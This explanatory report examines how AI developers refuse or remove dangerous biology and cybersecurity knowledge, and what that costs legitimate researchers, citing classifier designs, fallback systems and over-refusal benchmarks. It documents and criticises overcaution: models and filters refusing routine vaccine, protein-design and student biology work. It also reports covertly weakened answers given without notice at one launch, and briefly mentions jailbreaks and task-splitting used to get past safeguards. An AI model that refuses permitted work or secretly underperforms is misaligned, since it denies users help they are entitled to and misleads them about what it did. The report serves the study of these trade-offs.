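# Refusing or removing dangerous AI knowledge: the costs to legitimate dual-use users

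## Why the same request can be legitimate or dangerous

Large language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text that include virology papers, laboratory methods and analyses of malicious software. Most people who ask about these subjects are doing ordinary work, but a few may want to cause serious harm. Developers can keep dangerous knowledge from those few by having the model refuse some requests, or by removing the knowledge from the model so that no user can get it. Biologists, doctors and security staff often need the same knowledge an attacker would want, so both methods can hinder their work.

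*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025), which proposes reserving some answers for users whose credentials the developer has checked, gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Antibodies are immune proteins that bind to particular patches on a virus's surface, and vaccine designers need to know which patches. In *HPV16 neutralizing monoclonal antibodies show evidence for common developmental pathways*, Carter, Hurlburt and colleagues (2025) made copies of 70 antibodies from the immune cells of people vaccinated against human papillomavirus, a cause of cervical cancer, and identified which loops on the virus's main coat protein the antibodies needed in order to neutralise it. All five loops mattered for at least one antibody, and one loop mattered more often than the rest. This is routine vaccine science that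 anyone can read.

Someone who hoped to build a weapon could ask the general question too. A safety system would refuse an open request for help making a virus that evades the immune system but, as Wybitul points out, the same person could ask a series of mundane questions, including the one about antibodies. That question would be worded exactly like the vaccine designer's. The two people differ in who they are and why they want the answer, and neither fact is in the text. A request whose answer could serve legitimate work or serious harm, depending on who asks and why, is a dual-use request. Biology has many such requests. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* gives the example of research that maps how pathogens evolve, which helps health authorities prepare for outbreaks but could also expose blind spots in human immunity.

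Computer security has the same problem, perhaps in a sharper form, because defenders study attacks for a living. Someone might ask how a piece of malware survives a reboot, which is an example of persistence. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, defines persistence as keeping access to a system across restarts, changed passwords and other interruptions. A defender needs the answer because a cleaned machine may be infected again when it restarts if the malware's hidden startup entry is still there, while an attacker might want to copy the technique. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines requests from students defending live systems in a US collegiate competition, and observes that "how does this persistence mechanism work?" is worded the same whether a defender or an attacker asks it.

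Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a list of what its filters for Claude Fable 5 should and should not block. The list classes persistence as a high-risk activity to block, and malware reverse engineering, which means taking a malicious program apart to see how it works, as a benign activity to allow. The reboot question could fall under either heading, so the written policy does not settle whether to block it. Anthropic explains that context, meaning who is doing the work and under what authorisation, separates legitimate high-risk activities from harmful ones.

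Users can explain why they are making a request, but attackers can offer the same explanation. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models two requests to collect credentials from cloud storage and clear the logs. The requests differed only in their opening words, yet all three models refused one and complied with the other. Linder and colleagues conclude that stated purpose is a poor basis for the decision and that developers should look at the technical substance of the request. Wybitul also considers stated purpose unreliable, but argues that where the substance is ambiguous, developers need evidence from outside the conversation, such as an identity check or proof of an institutional post. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because substance is enough to decide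 on a request to write ransomware but gives no basis for deciding on one about antibodies.

### What refusal and removal leave inside the model

Refusal means withholding an answer while leaving the knowledge in the model. The model may decline because its developer trained it to, or a separate filter may block the request or the reply. This filter is usually a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that flags requests or answers in a restricted category.

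Capability removal means making a model unable to give certain help. One method is data filtering, in which the developer removes selected documents from the training data before training begins. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns). One model was trained on unfiltered text, and the others on text without the documents that a filter had flagged for dual-use biology, which came to about 8% of the total under the stricter filter. The filtered models knew much less about the targeted biology but did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tasks. They could still use the missing information when somebody supplied it in the prompt.

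The other way is unlearning, in which the developer changes a finished model so that it loses selected knowledge. Unlearning fits the definition less well because many methods mask the knowledge without deleting it, as Wybitul notes from earlier research. A model treated this way may appear to lack the information while still containing it, which makes it more like a model that refuses than the term "unlearning" suggests.

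A developer who leaves the knowledge in the model can decide which users get access to it. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a clear example already in use. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic has since followed with version 5.2 of each, are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to the public, while Mythos is available only to vetted people and organisations in security and the life sciences, with looser restrictions on their work. When a virologist becomes a verified user, meaning someone whose identity and sometimes purpose the developer has checked, the developer only has to relax the safeguards, without teaching the model anything new.

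A developer can't relax a restriction for legitimate users if the model never learned the material. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify. Moonshot cut hacking data before the release, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). In the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws in a controlled setting, the published model scored 81% and a version without the removal scored 90.5%, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the release. A security firm that downloads Kimi to test its own network gets the same weaker model as a criminal.

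Removing knowledge from a model removes it for every user by default, but a developer can avoid this by keeping two versions. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a technique that gathers the dangerous knowledge into a small part of the model's parameters during training. The developer can later cut that part out of the public version and keep the complete model for trusted users, but has to plan for this before training.

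### Over-refusal, under-refusal and collateral loss

Over-refusal, or a false positive, means blocking a request that the system should have answered, such as the vaccine designer's question about antibodies. Under-refusal, or a false negative, means answering a request that the system should have blocked. Because systems over-refuse, a block is weak evidence about the user, and Anthropic tells its users that being blocked does not by itself mean they have broken the rules.

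A system that has only the text of a dual-use request cannot avoid both over-refusal and under-refusal. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people ask the antibody question in the same words and one of them means harm. Refusing everyone produces 9,999 over-refusals, while answering everyone produces one under-refusal. A system that was better at interpreting questions would do no better, because all 10,000 requests are worded identically.

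Counting errors would favour answering, but a count ignores how serious each error is. Linder and colleagues argue that in cyberattacks, the benefit to defenders builds up across a great many users, while a small fraction of attacks does a disproportionate share of the harm. A single under-refusal might therefore outweigh thousands of over-refusals, or it might barely help the attacker if the answer is in a published paper. The dispute is often about how much a given answer adds to what an attacker could do anyway, which is much harder to measure than a refusal rate.

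When a developer removes dangerous knowledge from a model, the model can also lose harmless knowledge or skills, which is called collateral loss. For example, the stricter filter that O'Brien and colleagues used dropped documents containing two or more terms from a list that included "pathogen". The filter had no second check for what a document was about, so it might have dropped a page on hospital hygiene. O'Brien and colleagues designed it to err in this direction, and they saw no decline in unrelated abilities. But unrelated abilities are an easier test, because the knowledge most at risk is the ordinary microbiology closest to the dangerous material, which a clinician or student would ask about.

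Collateral loss may also be harder to notice than a refusal. A user who is openly refused knows that the system withheld something and can rephrase or look elsewhere, but a model with a gap in its knowledge may just give a vague or mistaken answer.

### Harmless, dual-use and highest-risk content

How much any of this matters depends on the subject of the request. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a test of which biological questions AI models refuse, sorts biological content into three kinds. Most of it is harmless, including general or widely known facts about risky subjects, and Marshall and colleagues would have models always answer questions about it. The second kind is dual-use research, such as detailed methods for engineering viruses or for measuring the amount of a pathogen in a sample, which working scientists need but which also have notable potential for misuse.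 The third is a very narrow set of highest-risk topics, such as how to obtain live dangerous pathogens or evade the screening of DNA orders. Hardly anyone has an honest reason to ask about these, but Marshall and colleagues make an exception for specially vetted biosecurity researchers, who need to check whether a model still has the knowledge after its developer tried to remove it.

These kinds are not sharply separated. Marshall and colleagues describe the threshold of risk as a gradient, and careful people can differ widely, as they do on the antibody question. In an illustrative table for pathogen biology, Wybitul puts viral surface proteins at the highest of three risk levels and would ask a vaccine researcher for a biosafety certificate. Under the BioTIER scheme, a question this general would arguably belong with the harmless content that a model should never refuse.

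The narrow top tier is also easier to define in biology than in security. Few legitimate users need instructions for acquiring a dangerous pathogen, but more need to know how an intruder gets past antivirus software. Anthropic prohibits some cyber activities outright for Fable 5, including developing malware and evading a target's defences, because it considers them far more useful to attackers than to defenders. Yet it acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques.

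Legitimate users are a mixed group. Biodefense researchers, who study dangerous agents to protect people from them, routinely need dual-use content, and so do many medical researchers. Clinicians and students more often want harmless content near the border, and SecureBio warns that heavy refusal could affect both groups. Security defenders include staff at large companies and people who work without an employer. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which loosens restrictions for approved security work, accepts applications from independent researchers, volunteers who maintain open-source software, and bug bounty hunters, who look for flaws in other people's software for a reward. Individuals can apply only for the lowest of its three access levels. A student working alone may have little to show beyond a passport and lack the certificates and registered address that a government laboratory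 can produce.

A model trained to refuse still has the dangerous knowledge, so its developer can make exceptions for legitimate users, but attackers can also get around the refusal. Removing the knowledge is harder to bypass, but it denies biodefense researchers the same answers it denies attackers. O'Brien and colleagues report that earlier safeguards on open-weight models failed within several hundred steps of further training, while their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps. Marshall and colleagues propose removing the highest-risk tier from training data and refusing it to nearly everyone, opening dual-use research to verified scientists with institutional oversight, and answering the rest freely. This limits removal to the content that the fewest legitimate users need, provided the filter removes only that tier. If the filter also removes dual-use material, the model will not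 be able to provide it even to verified scientists.

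## How refusal systems decide what to block

If the vaccine designer types the antibody question into Claude Fable 5.2, the version open to the public, the request must pass both the model's trained judgement and a set of classifiers that run alongside the model. One check can pass a request that the other blocks, and in biology the classifiers seem to stop far more legitimate users than the model does.

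### The path of a request

A model's own judgement comes from training, in which the developer rewards it for answering some requests and declining others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports the company's pre-release tests of this judgement, run with the classifiers switched off. Testers sent harmless requests on 16 sensitive subjects, in seven languages, through the API (which software developers use to connect their own programs to a model). The model refused none of them, and it responded safely to 94.67% of harmful requests. This suggests that the model rarely refuses just because a subject is sensitive, but the test provides little evidence about dual-use requests, because the harmless requests were clearly harmless.

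Anthropic repeated the test on its consumer site, Claude.ai, where it adds a system prompt (instructions that the model reads before the user's first message). Safe responses to harmful requests rose to 99.53%, and refusals of harmless requests rose to 0.34%. A developer can therefore make a model stricter without retraining it, with a small increase in refusals of harmless requests.

Classifiers add a separate check. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, they run on every request to Fable and examine everything the model reads, including memory from earlier chats, attached files and web search results. A virology paper that the vaccine designer attached could trigger a block even if the question would not. The classifiers can block a reply before it starts or cut it off partway. Those in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper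 on Anthropic's methods, judge a reply together with the conversation that led to it, because a list of temperatures and times may be a bread recipe or instructions for making something harmful.

Like a stated purpose, this context doesn't prove who the user is. A hospital can state in its system prompt that its users are doctors, but so can anyone with an API account. A chat history shows only what the user has said before, and a user with a protocol on university letterhead may simply have obtained a copy. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than the company's Opus 5 model. Outside testers also hid the overall aim of some security tasks from Fable 5.1 by splitting them into innocent-looking pieces.

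If no check stops a request, the user gets a full answer, or a partial one if the model leaves out the riskiest detail. When a classifier flags the request, the system can block it or fall back to a less capable model. Fable's flagged biology requests fall back to Opus 5, which has its own safeguards and may also refuse. In Claude's apps, the user sees a notice about the switch, and the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back. Changing back may not help, because the flagged message is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again.

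Developers who use the API get no fallback unless they set one up, so a flagged request stops. Anthropic also charges for biology requests that it blocks before the reply begins, to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards. This means a researcher whose request is wrongly blocked can pay for it without getting an answer from Fable.

Opus 5's answer to an everyday question may be nearly as good as Fable's, but on a hard research problem the user loses the extra ability that made Fable worth choosing. Fallbacks can also cause under-refusal. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks was rated slightly less well behaved than Mythos 5.1 alone in Anthropic's own tests, because the weaker models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused.

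A visible fallback is at least honest with the user. A biologist who received secretly weakened answers would have no reason to look elsewhere. When Fable 5 launched, it gave deliberately weakened help on requests about building advanced language models, with no notice to users. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, recorded the outcry, after which Anthropic apologised and switched to visible fallbacks.

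### Rules, thresholds and safety margins

A classifier learns what to flag from examples based on a written set of rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff write rules that separate allowed from restricted content, prepare training data that follow the rules, train the classifier on the data, and check that it still catches what it should. A rule might allow questions about how vaccines work and restrict questions about making a virus spread more easily. If the rules don't cover some ordinary activity, such as reading a lab report, the classifier has to extrapolate from the most similar examples.

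A typical classifier gives each request a score, and the system blocks requests that score above a threshold chosen by the developer. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more legitimate ones. To catch more harmful requests while blocking fewer legitimate ones, the developer needs a classifier that is better at telling them apart.

Some systems use two thresholds to save money. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on safeguards for Google's Gemini models, describes a cascade that starts with a probe, a very cheap classifier that works from the model's internal calculations. The system uses the probe's result when the score is below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and passes the uncertain cases in between to a slower, more expensive language model. A wider gap between the thresholds costs more because the second model examines more requests.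 The probe's training data include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, to make it less likely to flag a request because of a keyword.

Developers may also block some requests that they believe are harmless. Anthropic sorts biology requests into clearly benign, very likely benign, dual-use and clearly harmful. The classifier is meant to flag the last two, but Anthropic also has it flag some very likely benign requests as a safety margin. The margin protects against attackers who disguise a dangerous question as an almost innocent one, but it also blocks some honest users' questions near the boundary.

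Anthropic defines a false positive as a block on something the classifier was not meant to block. Blocked requests in the safety margin count as false positives, but blocked dual-use research does not, because the classifier is meant to catch it. If Fable refuses the vaccine designer's question because it concerns virology, she experiences an over-refusal, but the classifier has worked correctly by Anthropic's definition. The false-positive rate could therefore fall without helping her.

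### Why a low error rate still blocks many people

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier can block mostly legitimate ones. Suppose users send a million biology requests, 100 of them are harmful, and the classifier catches 95 of those. The number of legitimate requests it blocks then depends on its false-positive rate, the share of legitimate requests it flags by mistake.

| False-positive rate | Legitimate requests blocked | Harmful requests blocked | Legitimate share of all blocks |
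|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 95 | 91% |
| 1.5% | about 15,000 | 95 | 99.4% |
| 26.05% | about 260,000 | 95 | 99.96% |

In general, if *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of blocks that are correct is *ch* / (*ch* + *f*(1 − *h*)). When *h* is tiny, the result depends mainly on *f*. In this example, at least half the blocks would be correct only if the classifier flagged no more than about one legitimate request in 10,500.

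The harmful requests are invented, but the three false-positive rates come from real tests. The lowest is the refusal rate that *Constitutional Classifiers++* set for its classifiers in a comparison, measured on ordinary chatbot conversations. Most of those conversations are not about science, so the rate for specialists should be higher. The other two come from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier Anthropic paper. Its classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26.05%, about 17 times the MMLU rate, of those from GPQA, which contains much harder questions written by experts.

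The paper attributes most of this gap to the classifiers' limited understanding of technical material. Larger classifiers generally made fewer mistakes on the chemistry questions and were just as hard to bypass. Developers could therefore reduce some over-refusal of specialists by using larger classifiers, but these cost more to run on every request.

Errors also add up for people who use a model all day. At a false-positive rate of 1.5%, a chemist who sends 50 unrelated requests has about a 53% chance of at least one wrongful block. In practice, wrongful blocks are probably spread less evenly, because a researcher whose project is close to the boundary of what the system blocks will be blocked repeatedly, while a colleague never notices the safeguard.

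The threshold could still be right despite this, because one missed attack could do more harm than all the wrongful blocks, and a good fallback makes each of those blocks less harmful. But a company can't defend a safeguard to its users by quoting a low average error rate.

### Fable 5 and biology in 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with almost all biology blocked. Classifiers on its earlier models had covered only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company doubted that such narrow coverage was still enough, because well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research and the models had become much better at real science.

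One of its examples was a test on adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use to carry DNA into cells. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, and those in the same class as Fable 5 outperformed specialized protein software. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

Anthropic later explained that it had expected many false positives and accepted them. Its assessments indicated that Fable 5 could give an attacker capabilities unavailable elsewhere, and it thought sophisticated attackers would disguise their work as ordinary research. Building a more precise classifier would have kept the model from everyone, including people outside biology, for weeks or months longer.

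That is a reasonable defence of launching early. Biologists who used Claude's apps could still get answers from Opus 4.8, the fallback at the time, so they were little worse off than before. But they missed out on the better model that everyone else got. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also notes that a flagged request through the API got no answer unless the developer had enabled the fallback.

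Anthropic said at launch that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average does not reflect how broadly they blocked biology. *fable5 classifier fpr*, a small outside test, found that Fable 5 blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, while Opus 4.8 answered every one. Both figures can be right because most sessions have nothing to do with biology.

US export controls then interrupted access to the model. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model returned on 1 July with a new classifier against the jailbreak (a technique for getting around safeguards) that had prompted the controls. The broad biology block lasted until August. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* describes users whose sessions stopped mid-task over benign requests.

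Anthropic began the August update by rewriting the rules in the constitution to describe benign uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments and retrained the classifier on new data. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. People could now ask Fable to interpret lab results, explain symptoms or help with a biology course, and clinicians could get more help with their work.

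The 85% reduction applies only to biology fallbacks, so the effect on total fallbacks depends on what people use each product for. For example, if biology caused 60% of the fallbacks in a general chat app, the update would remove about half of the total, but if it caused 10% in a coding tool, the total would fall by less than a tenth. Programmers would have gained more from the September update to the cybersecurity classifiers.

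After the update, Fable 5 still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a fallback model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional research or drug development. The update therefore mostly helped patients, students and clinicians, whose questions had been in the safety margin. The vaccine designer gained little, because the classifier is supposed to cover that kind of question.

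Anthropic kept the same biology safeguards in version 5.1, released on 1 September, because it judged that the model could help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon, though it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Scientists who wanted more access had to apply for Mythos 5.1 through a verification programme. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) lists 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions among version 5.1's improvements, but this is the August reduction carried over from Fable 5.

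Version 5.2 followed on 9 November with the same arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable keeps strong biology safeguards and directs biomedical organisations to an expanded verification programme. The company's help page still advises against using any Fable model for professional biology and lists drug design among the subjects likely to trigger a fallback.

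In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the new model has not reached Anthropic's next level of biological risk, but complains that the company has not explained what test result would put it there. Biologists have a similar problem. Anthropic has made the public model much more useful for everyday biology since June, but hasn't said what evidence would persuade it to open research biology to people outside the programme.

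### Limiting the detail of an answer

Blocking by subject withholds the harmless parts of an answer along with the dangerous ones. OpenAI has tried to train its models to separate them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with two requests for the same electrical details of igniting firework material from a distance, one worded slightly more suspiciously than the other. OpenAI's o3 model, which was trained either to comply or to refuse, answered the neutral request in full and refused the other.

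The newer method, safe completion, focuses on the content of the answer. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In the next stage of training, each reply gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the model receives a reward of *h* × *s*, so it learns to give as much help as it safely can. A complete recipe for something dangerous might have *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might have *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.1, while a safe overview might have *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.6.

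The safety score depends on whether the reply would make harm materially easier, a test close to the one Linder and colleagues recommend for cybersecurity. For instance, a general account of how thieves steal cars is acceptable, but instructions are not. A user's stated intent can only make the model more restrictive. It should refuse even general information to a user who announces a plan to hurt someone.

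Yuan and colleagues tested safe completion on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. They compared o3 with GPT-5, the first product to use the method, and also compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. The comparison between the experimental models is fairer, since GPT-5 is also stronger than o3 in other ways. In that comparison, safe completion made answers to dual-use prompts safer and slightly more helpful. Helpfulness rose much more on malicious prompts, by over a full point on a four-point scale, where the model offered warnings and alternatives instead of a flat refusal.

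In a separate test of 620 prompts related to biological risk, the experimental model with safe completion was as safe as the one trained to refuse and scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Human reviewers also compared the experimental models' answers to 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy. They found the model with safe completion more helpful 53% of the time and the one trained to refuse more helpful 30% of the time, and rated the rest as ties.

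These results are good for people who would otherwise have been refused outright, but less clearly good for experts. An answer that covers part of a request or offers a useful alternative scores three out of four, so a virologist who needs one specific measurement could get a highly rated answer that omits it. The human reviewers had a record of good general office work, and Yuan and colleagues do not describe them as scientists. Some users also lose detail they used to get. In response to the neutral question, o3 gave the firework figures, whereas GPT-5 withheld them and suggested safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets. The older model's answer was more useful to a licensed display operator, but also to anyone intending harm.

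Partial answers also work only if the model stops in the right place. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without classifiers in 2026, the model sometimes refused a request about illegal drugs but then gave related practical detail. In one case it declined to name an injection dose but explained how to make the injection safer. Anthropic's graders marked many such replies as failures even when the model discouraged drug use, although a doctor or a drug charity might well have considered them good advice.

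## What refusals cost biologists and clinicians

The companies' figures describe their own systems, and each company decided what to count as a mistake. In 2026, three groups of outside researchers each gave the same biology requests to models from many developers. Their results differ widely, partly because the groups tested different kinds of work and counted different refusals as mistakes.

### Single questions near the risk boundary

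Marshall and colleagues built BioTIER, a test of 542 questions, around their three kinds of biological content. Of the questions, 249 cover the highest-risk topics, 149 cover dual-use research and 144 cover harmless biology. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the questions, and each one had to pass three rounds of expert review. The researchers asked 52 models from ten developers each question ten times, with no tools and no follow-up.

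Each model gets a refuse score, the share of highest-risk and dual-use questions it declined, and a permit score, the share of harmless questions it answered. A reply that gave only general or related information instead of what the user asked for counted as a refusal.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most risky questions, 96.4%, and answered the fewest harmless ones, 76.3%. At the other extreme, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only 5.6% of the risky questions. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, but Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7% and other Claude models answered between 86.3% and 89.4%.

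SecureBio, where most of the team works, calls over-refusal a minority failure mode, which is true in the sense that only a minority of models over-refuse. But a scientist usually works with one or two models, and SecureBio found the strongest guardrails on a few of the most capable ones, which scientists have most reason to use.

The harmless questions cover 24 topics, with six questions on each. Ten of the topics are deliberately close to the risk boundary, such as how pathogens evolve or how laboratories manage biosafety. Sonnet 4.6 refused 33 of the 144 questions in at least seven of ten attempts, and 23 of those 33 questions were on the ten boundary topics. Marshall and colleagues conclude that the model's safeguards are too strict near this boundary but do not restrict biology broadly.

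That seems mostly right, but the other ten refusals were on ordinary subjects, including three of the six protein engineering questions and two of the six structural biology questions. Sonnet 4.6 consistently refused about 38% of the boundary questions and 12% of the rest. Anthropic's models were also more likely than other developers' models to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones, which matters to students and teachers who want an explanation rather than a protocol.

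### Dual-use research and the over-refusal score

Like Anthropic's false-positive rate, the permit score leaves out a large group of legitimate users. Marshall and colleagues would reserve dual-use answers for verified scientists, so BioTIER counts refusing a general user's dual-use question as correct. One such question is how to isolate a virus from bat droppings, which is ordinary work for people who monitor wildlife for new diseases. Another comes from a scientist who wants help answering a biosafety committee's concerns about a vaccine project. The dual-use set also covers animal models of severe human disease.

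Sonnet 4.6 refused 146 of the 149 dual-use questions in at least seven of ten attempts. A virologist whom Anthropic had not verified would have lost nearly all of those answers, and each refusal would have raised the model's refuse score and left its permit score unchanged. If her work had required answers to all the harmless and dual-use questions, the model would have reliably refused 179 of 293, or 61%, by the same seven-in-ten threshold, although its official over-refusal rate is about 24%. The 61% depends on how many questions of each kind the experts wrote, so it is not an estimate for any real laboratory.

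The scoring is still defensible, because refusing strangers and admitting verified scientists is a coherent policy, and BioTIER tests how well a model refuses strangers. But a high permit score doesn't show that legitimate scientists lose little, at least while many of them remain unverified.

Marshall and colleagues retested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026 and found that its refuse score had risen from 45.5% to 73.5% since May, while its permit score had changed by about two points at most. They take this as evidence that a developer can improve safety without reducing usefulness, which is true for people with harmless questions. But the extra refusals covered both highest-risk and dual-use topics, so unverified virologists probably lost answers they had been getting in May.

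### Changes after a model's release

Two other models changed over roughly the same weeks as Gemini. The refuse score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2% to 52.3%, and that of xAI's Grok 4.20 fell from 80.2% to 68.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8's score stayed the same. Nearly all of Gemini's refusals in July came from a filter outside the model, whereas none had in May, so Google had apparently added safeguards to a model already in use.

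SecureBio now repeats the test regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the 144 harmless questions on 29 October and 56.7% on 5 November, while the model's refuse score stayed near 99%. SecureBio traced the increase to the filters and linked it to Anthropic's statement that it had continued to reduce false positives.

If Anthropic could unblock about 28 harmless questions in a week with no visible increase in dangerous answers, many of the earlier refusals probably gave little protection. This evidence covers only plainly worded questions, since BioTIER does not include jailbreaks or long conversations in which an attacker approaches the subject gradually. A score of 56.7% is also still poor, since all 52 models in the original study scored higher.

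These changes also make it hard for a laboratory to plan. A team that chose Opus 5.5 in October after testing it on its own questions would have had a noticeably different tool by November. That change would have helped the team, but the change to Gemini hurt the virologists who relied on it in May.

### Routine research tasks

Much scientific work with AI now consists of longer jobs in which a model reads data files, runs software and writes up a result. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on this kind of work. Fourteen experts wrote 61 routine tasks, each adapted from published research, and 46 fictional tasks that conceal a hazard. The team paired ten models with software that lets them use files and tools, making 16 combinations, and ran each combination three times on every task.

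Refusals ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Claude Opus models refused both kinds most often. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than tasks with concealed hazards, and the gap widened as the biosafety level of the work rose from 1 to 3 on the four-level scale.

Two of the tasks show how this can happen. A routine task asks for small proteins that would bind to a cobra toxin, work that resembles antivenom development. A hazardous one asks for advice on producing the protein in an attached file, and only someone who examines the file will find that the protein is a toxin. A filter that reacts to wording may block the first request because it contains the word "toxin" and allow the second. Across the 16 combinations, the refusal rates for routine and hazardous tasks had a correlation of 0.91, which Wintermute and colleagues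 attribute to a shared sensitivity to surface wording.

This result is partly due to the test's design, because the hazardous tasks were deliberately written without obvious warning words, while the routine tasks were full of them. We can't conclude that the filters would do as badly against real attackers, many of whom may be less careful. But the result shows that a biologist's ordinary vocabulary can be enough to stop a job.

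Most of the refusals came from filters that acted before the model had reasoned about the task. Filters blocked 40% of GPT-5.5's routine tasks, while the model declined 4%. Wintermute and colleagues expect that letting models reason about the underlying biology will work better. When they required models to judge whether each task was acceptable, GPT-5.5 and Grok caught 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazards, compared with 13% when simply asked to do the work.

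This improvement came with more rejections of routine tasks. In one GPT-5.5 setup, the model rejected 20% of them when it acted as judge, in addition to the 40% that the filter blocked. Asking a model to look for danger may simply make it more likely to reject any task. The samples were small because the filters had already removed so many tasks, so a larger test is needed.

Wintermute and colleagues do not claim that an ideal system would accept all 61 routine tasks. Some are dual-use, and a developer may reasonably choose a strict threshold. But a developer whose system refuses them is being stricter than the journals that published the original work. Unlike BioTIER's permit score, this test therefore reflects what working scientists lose when a system refuses dual-use research.

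A refusal also does more damage in a long task than in a chat. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) points out that a refusal at any step ends an automated protein-design job and leaves the scientist with no result. If each step independently had a 5% chance of refusal, a 20-step job would finish only about 36% of the time, though in practice refusals cluster in certain projects.

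LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle on using leading models for bioengineering in May 2026: "my daily experience is one of frustration". Boyle is one user, and he helped write the BioSecBench-Refusal benchmark, but his account fits the numbers.

### Matched requests in protein design

RefusalBench contains 141 protein-design requests in 47 sets of three. The requests in each set ask for the same kind of work and differ only in the biological target. One set, for example, asks for a protein that binds tightly to a target. In the benign version, the target is EGFR, a human protein that several cancer drugs act on. In the borderline version, it comes from the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, and in the dual-use version, it is a toxin on the US government's list of controlled agents.

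In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues sent every request five times to each of 19 models. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. On the benign requests alone, Kimi refused 91.5%, Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% and GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%. Three other Claude models refused about a third, and the remaining 13 models refused 6% or less.

When the target was a harmless human protein, the four Claude models together refused 10.1% of requests to predict a structure but 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. This suggests that the safeguards respond to how directly someone could use the output, as well as to the name of the target. But a usable enzyme may be exactly what a drug developer is trying to produce.

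Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each refused about 33% of the benign requests, while Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. All three refused every dual-use request. Weidener and colleagues therefore call version 4.7 a regression, with more harm to legitimate users and no gain in detection. The harm to users is clear, but the test could not have shown a gain, because detection was already at 100% and none of the requests were disguised. A stricter filter might stop disguised requests that would get past the earlier versions.

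Weidener and colleagues compare models by subtracting the refusal rate on benign requests from the rate on dual-use requests. A model that refused every dual-use request and no benign ones would score 1, and a model that refused everything would score 0. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787 (0.817 − 0.030), and Opus 4.7 scored 0.234. Kimi scored only 0.038 because it refused nearly everything, which shows that a high refusal rate is not proof of good judgement.

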